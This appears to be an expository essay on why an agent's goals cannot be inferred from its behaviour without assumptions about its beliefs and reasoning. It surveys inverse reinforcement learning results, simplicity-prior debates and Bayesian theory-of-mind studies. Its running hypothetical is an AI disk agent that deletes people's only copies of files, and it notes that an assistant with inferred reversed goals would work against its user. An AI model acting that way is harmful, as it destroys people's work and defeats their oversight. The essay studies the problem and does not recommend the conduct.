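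An experimenter who can build any environment can remove this second ambiguity completely. He first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find which state it values most and which least. Then, for each remaining state, he offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the best state is worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the best, the remaining state is worth 0.7. Since he can test many states at once and halve the uncertainty each time, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision he wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a related 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough if their transition probabilities differ sufficiently.

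Both methods assume that the agent knows how each environment works. Suppose the gamble really has a 70% chance of the best state but the agent thinks the chance is 40%. If the agent is indifferent between the gamble and staying in its current state, that state is worth 0.4 to it, but the experimenter records 0.7.

Armstrong and Mindermann present the unknown planner as a third kind of ambiguity. It is worse than the two kinds Amin and Singh describe because seeing the agent perform more tasks may not reduce it.

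### Slight errors about what the agent believes

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) found that whether a nearly correct model of an agent leads to a nearly correct goal depends on the kind of error in the model. They examined agents that choose better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes slip. If the observer is wrong only about how often the agent slips, the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly, but this isn't guaranteed if the observer is wrong about the transition function the agent plans with. At the time, they presumed that a small error in the transition function would do little harm.

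Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved otherwise in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. With any error about the transition function, however small, the observer cannot guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one is below 0.5. The result covers all the standard models of behaviour, including perfect optimality.

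This applies to false beliefs because an observer who assumes that a slightly mistaken agent has true beliefs is using a slightly wrong transition function. Suppose a lever turns on a green light or a red light with equal probability. An agent values green at 100 and red at −100, and wrongly believes that green has a 51% chance. It expects 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 2 from the lever, so it pulls the lever instead of taking a sure reward of 1. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the true odds can conclude only that the two lights are worth more than 1 on average. Values of −98 for green and 102 for red would fit, even though they reverse the agent's preference. An assistant that accepted those values would pull the lever for the agent, although the lever is worth 0 by the agent's real values, less than the sure reward.

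Even with a correct model of the agent, the problem remains if the assistant then works in a new environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that reward functions an observer cannot tell apart in one environment can be at the maximum distance of 1 from each other in another, even if the two environments differ in only one state.

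These are again worst cases, and they depend on the observer allowing almost any reward function. Skalse and Abate suggest that a shorter list of candidates might exclude the troublesome ones, as it would if we knew the agent in the example didn't care about the colour of lights. But the list would also have to include the agent's real goal, which the observer doesn't know.

### A perfect planner with false beliefs

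So far the planner could contain any kind of error. Suppose the observer now learns that the agent is perfectly rational, meaning that it always follows the best policy according to its world model, and that only this model, its representation of how its actions change the world, can be wrong. Even then, a simple construction shows that any goal about states fits any behaviour.

Take any policy π, and any reward function that depends only on which state the agent arrives in and is not the same for all of them. Let s⁺ be a state with the highest reward and s⁻ a state with the lowest. Now suppose the agent believes that, wherever it is, the action π recommends is certain to lead to s⁺ and every other action is certain to lead to s⁻. By following π, it expects the highest reward at every step. A single departure would cost it R(s⁺) − R(s⁻) at that step, and it could not make up the loss later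 because it already expects the maximum from then on. The best policy for this agent is therefore π. (If the reward is the same for all states, every policy is optimal anyway.)

For example, suppose an agent looks after a disk that can be cluttered, tidy or wiped. A wiped disk has plenty of space, but someone has lost their only copy of a file. The agent can delete or wait, and its policy is to delete when the disk is cluttered and wait otherwise. In fact, deleting always wipes the disk, and waiting leaves it as it was.

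A protective agent values arriving at tidy, cluttered and wiped at 1, 0.5 and 0. A destructive agent values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The construction gives them these beliefs:

| State and action | True result | Protective agent expects | Destructive agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered, delete (its policy) | Wiped | Tidy | Wiped |
| Cluttered, wait | Cluttered | Wiped | Tidy |
| Tidy, wait (its policy) | Tidy | Tidy | Wiped |
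| Tidy, delete | Wiped | Wiped | Tidy |
| Wiped, wait (its policy) | Wiped | Tidy | Wiped |
| Wiped, delete | Wiped | Wiped | Tidy |

Suppose each agent discounts the future by a factor γ of 0.9 per step, so that a reward two steps later counts for 0.81 of its value. Following the policy is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Departing from it once is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. So both agents prefer the same action in every state by the same margin, although one wants to protect people's work and the other wants to destroy it.

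The construction works for any number of environments, since the agent may have a different false belief in each. Amin and Singh's experimenter could build any number of mazes, and the agent might have believed that whatever it did in each one led to the best state. The construction needs a reward that depends only on states. If the agent also enjoys some actions for their own sake, its beliefs about where its actions lead cannot always outweigh that enjoyment.

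### Whether experience would correct the beliefs

The natural reply is that the agent would soon see that these beliefs were false and drop them. When the disk is cluttered, the protective agent deletes, expecting a tidy disk, but gets a wiped one. It then waits, expecting the disk to become tidy, but the disk stays wiped. If it learned from this, it would not expect deletion to help with the next cluttered disk. An observer who saw it keep deleting could then reject the innocent explanation.

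The reply works under four conditions, each of which can fail: the false belief concerns an action the agent takes, the agent can see the result, it learns from what it sees, and it gets another chance to act.

- The destructive agent, starting from a cluttered disk, never sees anything that contradicts its beliefs. It expects deletion to wipe the disk, which it does, and it expects the disk to stay wiped. Its mistakes are all about actions it never tries or states it never reaches. Reinforcement learning has a version of this problem. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, a standard learning method reliably finds the true values only if it tries every action in every state over and over, and an agent that always takes the action it currently thinks best will not do this.
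- An agent that checks only the amount of free space cannot tell a tidy disk from a wiped one, so it could go on deleting people's work in the belief that it was tidying up.
- An agent can follow the rules of probability perfectly and still learn nothing. Suppose it treats each disk as unrelated to all the others and gives deletion a 99% chance of leaving any disk tidy. It will put every wiped disk down to bad luck and delete again on the next one. To exclude this agent, the observer has to assume that it generalises from experience in an ordinary way, which is a form of charity.
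- The first deletion may already have done the harm. The protective agent doesn't need all the strange beliefs in the table. If it believes that deleting on a cluttered disk leaves it tidy, and is right about everything else, it will follow the same policy. That is an ordinary mistake, and experience corrects it only after somebody's work has gone.

The observer can restore some of these conditions himself. If he starts the destructive agent on a tidy disk, it will wait because it expects the disk to be wiped, and it will see that the disk stays tidy. If it keeps waiting after many such trials, he has good reason to doubt that it wants to destroy anything.

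### The same behaviour with no false belief

Even if the reply succeeds and the observer can assume that the agent's beliefs are true, this assumption won't lead him to the right goal if the agent is mistaken. For any mistaken agent, a second simple construction produces an agent with the same behaviour but true beliefs and a different goal.

Let T′ be the transition function that the mistaken agent believes in. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward it expects if it takes action a in state s and does the best it can afterwards, and let V(s) be the highest value of Q(s, a) in that state. Using the true transition function T, define a new reward function:

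R′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

An agent with this reward function and true beliefs values action a in state s at the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

R′(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) = Q(s, a)

The last terms cancel, so it values every action exactly as the mistaken agent does. (These must be its values because the equation for optimal values has only one solution when γ is below 1.) This works because any set of action values corresponds to some reward function, as Skalse and Abate note in a footnote to their 2022 paper. Since the two agents agree on the value of every action, they would also choose lower-valued actions equally often if they chose with some randomness.

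We can try this on the protective agent whose only mistake is believing that deleting on a cluttered disk leaves the disk tidy. It values deleting there at 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. It values waiting there at 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, because it expects to delete on the next step. It values a wiped disk at 0.

The agent with true beliefs knows that deletion wipes the disk, so its reward for deleting must be 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 10. Its reward for waiting is still 9.5 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.5, and all its other rewards are unchanged. Dividing every reward by 10 would bring them within Armstrong and Mindermann's range without affecting any choice. The agent with false beliefs deletes because it expects the disk to stay tidy forever, while the agent with true beliefs knows that it is destroying somebody's work and gets as much reward from that one deletion as it would from an endlessly tidy disk.

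An observer may find it implausible that an agent enjoys deletion so much, and insist that rewards depend only on the state of the disk. This excludes the second agent but not a careless one that has true beliefs and dislikes clutter more than lost work. Suppose this agent values arriving at a tidy disk at 1, a wiped disk at 0.5 and a cluttered disk at 0. On a cluttered disk, deleting is worth 5 to it and waiting is worth 4.5. On a tidy disk, waiting is worth 10 and deleting is worth 5. It therefore follows the same policy as the protective agent. Requiring true beliefs and state-based rewards still rules out the destructive agent, because it would have deleted on the tidy disk.

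The mistaken agent and its accurate double can still behave differently in a new environment. The formula for R′ contains the old environment's transition probabilities, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that reward functions that fit equally well under one set of transition probabilities can predict different behaviour under another. But to use the new environment as a test, the observer has to know what each agent would believe about it.

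Economists usually avoid the difficulty by assuming rational expectations, which means people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The same survey describes this as a strong assumption but shows why economists need something like it. By its count, a problem with three states and two actions has 22 unknown numbers describing the agent's rewards, beliefs and discounting, but the agent's policy supplies only 3, even if it is partly random.

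Sometimes it is easier to assume the goal than the beliefs. The survey describes a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues that inferred what professional tennis players believe about where to aim their serves. The researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game, and they restricted the form the beliefs could take. Under those assumptions, a poor choice of serve reveals a false belief. A company testing an AI agent cannot use this method as easily, because the company is trying to find out the agent's goal.

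## Whether simplicity can pick out the true goals

Most of the troublesome explanations in the previous section look contrived. Few people would believe that an agent always thinks its next action leads to the best possible state, because simpler explanations are available. If an observer could turn this preference for simplicity into a rule, they might be able to infer an agent's goals without first learning how it reasons.

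### The case for simplicity

Scientists routinely use simplicity to choose between explanations that fit the same data. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements, but a physicist whose points lie along a straight line draws the line. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a preference for simplicity usually overcomes no-free-lunch results, and they find it surprising that this preference fails when inferring goals.

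A search for short descriptions also seems likely to find goals, because a short goal can explain much of a system's behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network that proposes its moves plays well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts much of what it does. For a falling stone, however, Newton's laws give the shorter account, because supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola.

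Goals may also be more useful than habits for predicting behavior in unfamiliar situations. If a commuter's train stops in a strange town, a list of her habits is little help in predicting what she will do, but knowing that she wants to get home helps.

### Measuring simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a full description of it. A million sevens in a row have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million digits from rolls of a ten-sided die almost certainly need a program about as long as the digits.

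A simplicity prior gives an explanation K bits long a probability proportional to 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the probability. If two explanations predict an agent's behaviour perfectly, the behaviour cannot change their relative probability. An explanation that is 10 bits shorter than the other therefore stays 1,024 times as likely, however long the observer watches.

These lengths depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most the number of bits needed to describe one language in the other. That number is fixed for any two languages, but it can be arbitrarily large. For example, someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for their favourite explanation. Researchers have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

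### Short explanations that explain nothing

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function together. For any policy π, they construct three degenerate pairs:

- The indifferent planner returns π for every reward function, and the reward is 0 everywhere. This agent wants nothing and behaves as it does anyway.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for the action that π recommends and 0 for any other. This agent wants only to do exactly what it does.
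- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for the action that π recommends and 0 for any other. This agent hates everything it does.

All three are consistent with the deletion of the folder, but none involves the folder's contents or what the agent believed about the folder.

To show that these pairs are short, Armstrong and Mindermann start from any pair (p, R) that fits the policy. A program that prints this pair needs only a few more lines to apply p to R, which gives π, and then to wrap π up as one of the degenerate pairs. They call a language c-reasonable if this rewrapping, or reversing the signs of p and R, never adds more than c bits. Let (p*, R*) be the shortest pair that fits. Then, for the indifferent planner,

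K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ K(p*, R*) + c

and the same bound holds for the other two. All three degenerate pairs are therefore within c bits of the shortest possible explanation.

A second result concerns opposite goals. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

so the reversed pair fits the behaviour too. Reversing the signs adds at most c bits, and reversing them again restores the original pair, so the lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c bits in either direction. Suppose the sensible account of an agent is that it tries to protect people's work and usually succeeds. The reversed account is that it tries to destroy people's work and is just as reliably bad at it. Simplicity gives an observer little or no reason to prefer the first.

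### Whether the sensible explanation is longer

Neither proof shows how complex the sensible pair is, meaning the pair that matches human judgements about when someone is acting rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that its complexity is well above the minimum, in which case a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate pairs over it. They give three informal arguments for this, all about humans.

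Their first argument is that human error is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner has to give the size of this effect in every case and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Social skills are very hard to program even though people find them easy, and the same may be true of judging one another's rationality.

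Second, people disagree about what is rational in the same behaviour. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. People also give different answers to well-known puzzles about rational choice, and some change their answer after hearing an argument. Picking one sensible pair therefore requires information about whose judgement to follow, and the policy does not contain that information.

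Philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour, without finding one. Economists often assume that people choose what they want. This is a useful approximation, but someone who misses an achievable goal may not have wanted to miss it.

### The comparison with physics

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that all of this is consistent with the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, his name for the idea that the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. Each degenerate pair contains the policy, and the shortest way to write the policy might be "apply this sensible planner to this sensible reward function". Each degenerate pair would then contain the sensible pair plus a little more, which would make it slightly longer.

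He argued that the three arguments do not account for this possibility. The first shows that the sensible pair is long, but not that anything else is shorter. The second rests on a confusion between information and length. A program that prints the first million primes is much shorter than the list of them, even though the program contains a method for finding primes and the list does not. In reply to the third, he pointed out that physicists have not finished finding the laws of nature either.

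Kokotajlo also thought the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by laws L and initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. One degenerate alternative is that the universe began empty and its only law is "E happens". Another is that it began with all of E already laid out and its only law does nothing. These pairs are also nearly as short as the best pair, L and C, because they can write E as L(C). The same argument would therefore imply that simplicity cannot help us find the laws of nature, which few philosophers of science would accept.

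Stuart Armstrong answered by comparing the pairs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two detailed and partly unrelated pictures must be larger than one that unpacks into only the first. The sensible pair generates the policy and a detailed record of where the person falls short of her own goals. The degenerate pairs generate the policy and an almost blank record, so the sensible pair must be longer unless there is a simple way to derive the record from the policy, and nobody has found one. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes his hypothesis is false. If the shortest program for the policy computes it from the sensible pair, the record adds almost no length.

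A standard identity about Kolmogorov complexity makes the disagreement precise. Because the pair determines the policy,

K(p, R) ≈ K(π) + K(p, R | π)

where the last term is the number of bits needed to specify the pair for someone who already has the shortest program for the policy. Kokotajlo's hypothesis is that this term is close to zero, while Armstrong thinks it is large. Neither of them has measured it.

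Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, sided with Armstrong but partly accepted the comparison with physics. He agreed that choosing laws by length and accuracy alone would probably give a split that predicts well but fails on questions about what would have happened otherwise. In Kokotajlo's example, the law "E happens" implies that posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. If laws chosen this way did answer such questions, Shah would expect it to be because the world really runs on simple laws that work for any initial conditions. But he would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour. He added that if many pairs are about as complex as the correct one, the correct one is unlikely to be the shortest. Kokotajlo answered that pairs about as complex as the correct one are not equally complex, because adding a twist to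 a theory always makes it longer.

Another participant suggested requiring the explanation to fit what people say about themselves, such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising now". Armstrong replied that an observer needs the same kind of assumptions to decide whether such a remark is sincere and what it refers to.

The proof that the degenerate pairs are nearly minimal still holds after this exchange, but it is weaker than it sounds. If the wrapping adds 20 bits and Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, the sensible pair is about a million times as probable as any one of the degenerate pairs. The conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer remains unproved. It is plausible for people, whose brains did not evolve as a planner attached to a reward function, and less plausible for a chess program whose code contains an explicit goal and a search for moves that achieve it. Its plausibility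 is harder to judge for a trained network, because the shortest program for the network's behaviour might rerun its training. That program would contain the reward that the developers used, which is not necessarily the goal that the network learned.

The result about opposite goals is sturdier because it holds whether or not the conjecture is true. Reversing the signs may add no complexity, since "choose the smallest" is about as short as "choose the largest". Kokotajlo objected that one can add a double negation to any theory. In physics this is harmless because both versions make the same predictions, but an assistant that adopted the reversed goal would work against the person it was meant to help. An observer can break the tie by assuming that agents tend to get what they want. Armstrong agreed that a couple of bits of information like this would exclude the degenerate pairs, but he expected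 slightly less degenerate pairs to take their place. He thought that an observer who excluded those too would end up specifying the sensible pair by hand.

### Counting running time

Kokotajlo doubted that program length alone was the right measure of simplicity. A short program might simulate an entire universe until somebody in it happened to write down a person's policy, and then read the policy off, but it would take extremely long to run. A speed prior penalises running time as well as length, which is reasonable for a mind that has to act promptly.

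Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length. The indifferent planner ignores its reward function and runs the policy, so it is about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner would be slower if it ran the policy again to check the reward of each action. But if it can read the reward function's code, it can detect that the code is only a wrapper around the policy and run the policy once. The degenerate pairs therefore stay close to the minimum. Kokotajlo's reply still applies, since the sensible pair might be the minimum on this measure too.

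Limiting the complexity of only one component doesn't help either. The indifferent planner is paired with the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similar in length, as some people have suggested, doesn't solve the problem, because an agent could be indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half, which spreads the length between them.

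### What a false belief costs

Kokotajlo gives an example in which simplicity seems to work. A man says he cares about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously, and gives to ineffective causes. We can suppose that he does care and add a separate excuse for each failure, or suppose that he wants to look caring. The second explanation is shorter, and many people would accept it for roughly that reason. False beliefs are excuses of this kind, and each one adds bits to the observer's explanation.

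Neither Kokotajlo nor Armstrong and Mindermann work out what this implies for telling mistakes from bad values, but a rough comparison of description lengths gives some idea. Suppose the observer has a description of the environment, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. A model of the agent can then give it true beliefs with a short instruction to use that description, but must add an exception for any false belief. Preferring simpler models therefore has partly the same effect as a principle of charity, because it favors models in which the agent's beliefs are true.

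The disk-maintenance agent described earlier deletes when the disk is cluttered and waits when it is tidy or wiped. Deleting actually wipes the disk. Each of the six combinations of state and action has one true result and two false ones, so the agent could have any of 12 single false beliefs. Specifying one of them takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Two of the 12 would make an agent with protective values behave this way, if it waits whenever it is indifferent. One is that deleting tidies a cluttered disk, and the other is that a wiped disk becomes tidy if left alone, perhaps because a backup restores it.

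The careless agent has true beliefs and values a tidy disk at 1, a wiped disk at 0.5 and a cluttered disk at 0. The protective agent assigns the same three numbers in a different order, so its values take the same number of bits to describe. If the descriptions of all 12 errors are equally long, each mistaken account is a twelfth as probable as the careless account. There are two mistaken accounts, so simplicity favours carelessness by 6 to 1, or by slightly more if we also count the bits needed to state that there is an error.

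But the observer might also start with a description of ordinary human values. Protective values then add almost nothing to the length of the description, and carelessness becomes an exception, one of the five other ways to order the three numbers. If an exception about values starts out as likely as an exception about beliefs, the careless account gets a weight of 1/5 and the two mistaken accounts together get 2/12, so the odds fall to 6 to 5 in favor of the careless account. The result depends on what the observer can refer to without lengthening the description, and a simplicity prior does not settle that.

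False beliefs can also be cheap when they come straight from the policy. The earlier construction gave an agent the belief that whatever π recommends leads to the best state and everything else leads to the worst. The rule for building this world model is short, so the whole interpretation needs only the policy, the goal and a few extra bits:

K(interpretation) ≤ K(π) + K(R) + a constant

Any simple goal about states, such as protecting people's work or destroying it, therefore has an interpretation whose complexity is close to the minimum. This repeats the degenerate result, with absurd beliefs in place of an absurd planner.

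The formula also shows when simplicity lets us reject such an interpretation. If a short goal, true beliefs and a general planning method generate a very long policy, the policy-based world model uses extra bits to store behaviour that the goal already explains. This applies to a Go program that beats every opponent, but not to an agent whose whole policy is "delete when the disk is cluttered", because that policy is already so short that a goal could hardly compress it.

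Two sensible accounts of what an agent wants and believes can be about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. The cards alone make that unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may be judging her chances by the cards and want the money, or she may be judging them by Bob's confidence and want to flatter him by letting him win. Armstrong and Mindermann write each version of Alice as a short program with the same structure. One estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are above a half, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are below a half. The two versions have opposite goals and different beliefs, but each acts rationally given her own, and neither program is noticeably simpler.

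An agent's competence can rule out some false beliefs without appeal to simplicity. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that agents that perform robustly well under uncertainty must encode approximately correct information about how their actions change the world, if they can fully observe its state. If they can observe only part of it, they need something like a memory of beliefs. An agent that succeeds at many different assigned tasks on a disk is therefore unlikely to be badly wrong about what deletion does. But the observer has to know what counts as success, and an agent with a good overall record could still be mistaken about one folder.

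### Goals or mere reactions

Orseau and colleagues use simplicity to judge whether a system is better described as pursuing a goal at all, a question that comes before which goal it has. They compare describing the system as a "device", which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, with describing it as an "agent", which has a goal and usually takes the best action for it, with occasional random slips. They give each kind of description a prior probability of one half and update on the system's behaviour. In the full theory, rules and goals with shorter descriptions get more weight.

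Their experiments use a simpler version with a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons, or as a device that reacts to its last move and the kind of square in front of it. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description won by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description won by more than 900 to 1. The agent description also won easily when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because the reactive rules explained that route even less well.

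In these tests, the modelled agent knows the map, so a detour caused by a false belief about where the walls are would count as a series of random slips. In another test, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon but turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. Orseau and colleagues explain this as a change of goal, and the agent description is preferred only if the model allows such changes. A triangle that wanted the green balloon all along, but discovered halfway that it was wrong about the balloon's location, could take the same path. The general theory does allow an agent to be uncertain about its environment and to learn by Bayesian updating, but the experiments do not use this.

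The experiments also avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by allowing only four goals, none of which is "do exactly what I do". Orseau and colleagues recognise the danger in the general case. If every device can be described as an agent, then everything may look like an agent under a speed prior, because the prior doesn't penalise the agent's planning. They suggest compensating by penalising a goal's length twice as heavily.

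Later work changes what the observer measures or assumes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how far a system can be seen as optimising a goal, rather than identifying which goal it has, and extends this measure to arbitrary variables in a causal model. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) assigns beliefs as well as goals, and treats an agent as trying to make some goal event as probable as possible. It also discusses requiring these interpretations to be consistent over time, so that the beliefs assigned at one moment fit with those assigned later. This requirement excludes beliefs that change for no reason, but it allows both the mistaken and the careless readings of the folder case, because the agent in each reading can update normally on the same evidence.

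### Kosoy's measure

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy directly disagreed with Armstrong and Mindermann, arguing that an observer can attribute goals based on behaviour. Under her proposal, the observer looks for a goal whose description is much shorter than that of any policy that achieves it equally well, rather than for the shortest explanation.

The measure considers every computable utility function U and every universal computer M. The computer fixes the agent's starting beliefs, which are a simplicity prior over all computable environments with lengths measured on M. The score of a policy π is the largest value, over all choices of U and M, of

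K(simplest policy that does at least as well as π) − K(U, M)

where "does at least as well" means by the standard of U, given the beliefs that M fixes. A high score means that the policy is hard to match, although its goal and starting beliefs are easy to describe.

Kosoy points out that a utility function that merely rewards following π scores about zero or less, because describing it takes about as many bits as describing π. The other degenerate pairs also fail. If the agent wants nothing, every policy does equally well, so the simplest one is trivial. If its goal is the reverse of what it achieves, a trivial policy does at least as well. World models copied from the policy fail because M would have to contain the policy.

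Besides simplicity, Kosoy's measure favors interpretations on which the agent is good at getting what it wants, which is an assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that an observer needs some such assumption, so the measure can succeed without refuting their proof. It is also least informative about agents that reason badly, which were Armstrong and Mindermann's main concern.

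No one has shown that the measure picks out a single goal, either. Kosoy begins with the easier case in which the observer already knows the agent's starting beliefs. She conjectured that if a perfect agent's policy is optimal for two utility functions, then around any given history one is a rescaled version of the other. She has since marked the conjecture as false in that form, though other versions may be true.

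When the beliefs are also unknown, the product identity applies again, and each policy has the same expected utility under the mistaken reading as under the careless one. The same policies therefore do at least as well as the agent's under both readings, so the first term of the score is equal and the measure can separate the readings only by the description length K(U, M). An odd prior and an odd utility function might each take a few bits to describe, and which description is shorter may depend on the programming language.

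This ambiguity matters less for Kosoy's intended use. She wants an AI assistant to maximise its user's utility as judged by the user's own starting beliefs, updated on any further evidence the assistant has. If the assistant takes the utility and the starting beliefs from the same reading, it will rank its options the same way on either reading, provided that both readings give the evidence the same probability in each state. Unlike the company that lost the folder, the assistant doesn't need to find out which reading is true.

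## Inferring beliefs and goals together from a restricted model of error

The no-free-lunch argument shows that an observer cannot separate an agent's goals from its mistakes without assuming something about how the agent reasons. He can make progress by limiting the mistakes he considers. Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers usually assume that the agent acts sensibly on its beliefs, apart from random slips and a short list of known errors. They then work out which combination of goals, beliefs and errors best explains the agent's behavior.

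### The calculation

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a compact formula for this inference, based on earlier work by Chris Baker and others. Let g be the agent's goal, bₜ its belief at time t, aₜ its action and sₜ the real state of the world. The probability of a goal and a history of beliefs, given the actions, is

P(g, b₀…b_T | a₁…a_T) ∝ Σ P(g) × P(s₀) × P(b₀ | s₀) × Π [P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) × P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) × P(bₜ | sₜ)]

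The sum is over every sequence of states the world might have gone through, and the product is over the time steps. The sign ∝ means that the observer still has to divide the results by their total, so that they add up to 1. The factors are:

- P(g) is the probability of the goal before the observer sees any behaviour.
- P(s₀) is the probability that the world starts in state s₀, which the observer may not know.
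- P(b₀ | s₀) is the probability that the agent starts with belief b₀ when the world is in that state.
- P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) is the probability that an agent with that belief and goal takes the action. Most models make it proportional to exp(β × EU), where EU is the action's expected utility given what the agent believes. A large β means that the agent rarely slips, and a β of 0 means that it acts at random.
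- P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) is the probability that the action really has that result.
- P(bₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the agent believes bₜ when the world has reached state sₜ.

The agent's choice depends on what it believes, but the result depends on the true state, so the formula allows for mistakes. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* then assumes, however, that the agent always knows the true state, and an observer who assumes this can never infer a false belief.

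Suppose an observer thinks the agent has either ordinary values (1 for deleting a duplicate and −5 for deleting an only copy) or careless values (9 and −0.56, respectively). He assumes that the agent starts with even odds that the folder is a duplicate and reads the edit log either correctly or backwards, and he ignores random slips. He gives ordinary values a prior probability of 0.9 and a backwards reading 0.05. The log shows a recent edit, which makes a duplicate 10% likely, and the agent deletes the folder.

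An agent with ordinary values deletes the folder only if it misreads the log, so that explanation has a weight of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. A careless agent deletes the folder either way, so that explanation has a weight of 0.1. The probability that the agent is careless is therefore 0.1/0.145, or about 69%. If the observer had thought misreadings were four times as common, this probability would be about 36%.

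A second folder, with no recent edit, would let the observer tell whether the agent is careless, because under his assumptions only a careless agent would delete it. But those assumptions leave out the possibility, discussed earlier, that the agent has ordinary values and starts out expecting duplicates. If the agent is like that, the observer will wrongly become certain that it is careless.

### Food trucks

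*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) tested whether people reason in roughly this way. Participants watched animations of a hungry student crossing a campus where Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks park. The trucks have only two parking spots, and a building may hide one of them from the student. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck but walks past it to look behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

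A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at once, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed behind the building. The best explanation is that the student wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there, although that truck never appeared.

In the model, each step costs 1, eating at a truck is worth between −20 and 100, and the student updates by Bayes' rule on whatever comes into view. A strong desire can still make up for a weak belief, since a student who badly wants Mexican food may check the hidden spot even if they think the truck is unlikely to be there. The limits on the rewards restrict how far this can go. The model also assumes that a truck is worth the same to the student wherever it parks, which rules out the state-dependent utilities that made the two readings of the folder equivalent.

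Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had first expected to find in the hidden spot. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the full model and with two reduced versions.

| Model | Correlation with ratings of desires | Correlation with ratings of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 |
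| Student has beliefs but never updates them | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Leaving out false beliefs made the model worse at matching people's judgments about both desires and beliefs. Even the full model matched judgments about beliefs less well than those about desires. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because movement often points directly at a goal, as when someone reaches for a glass, while no movement shows as plainly what that person thinks is in the glass.

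The study was small, and the analysis covers only 54 of the 78 animations because many participants found the ones that paused halfway confusing. The animated student had no real beliefs or desires, so the correlations show that the model's inferences are similar to people's, but not how often people's inferences are correct.

### Donuts and noodles

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) added a second kind of error, in which people plan one thing and then give in to temptation. Its agents may multiply the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). If k is 1 and each step is a day, an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, the agent changes its mind and takes the $100. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee such reversals, while a "sophisticated" one plans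 around them.

In one scene, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch of the shop was closer to where she started, so a simple wish for donuts doesn't explain her route. She may have been unaware that the nearer branch was open, preferred the farther one, or wanted the café but given in to temptation.

Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids a tempting donut shop and passes a closed noodle shop. She could be using sophisticated planning to avoid the donuts. Or she may have wanted noodles, wrongly believed that the noodle shop was open, and settled for the café when she found it closed. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, a strong preference for noodles best explains her route, but if she knew it was closed, we can't infer from the route how much she likes them.

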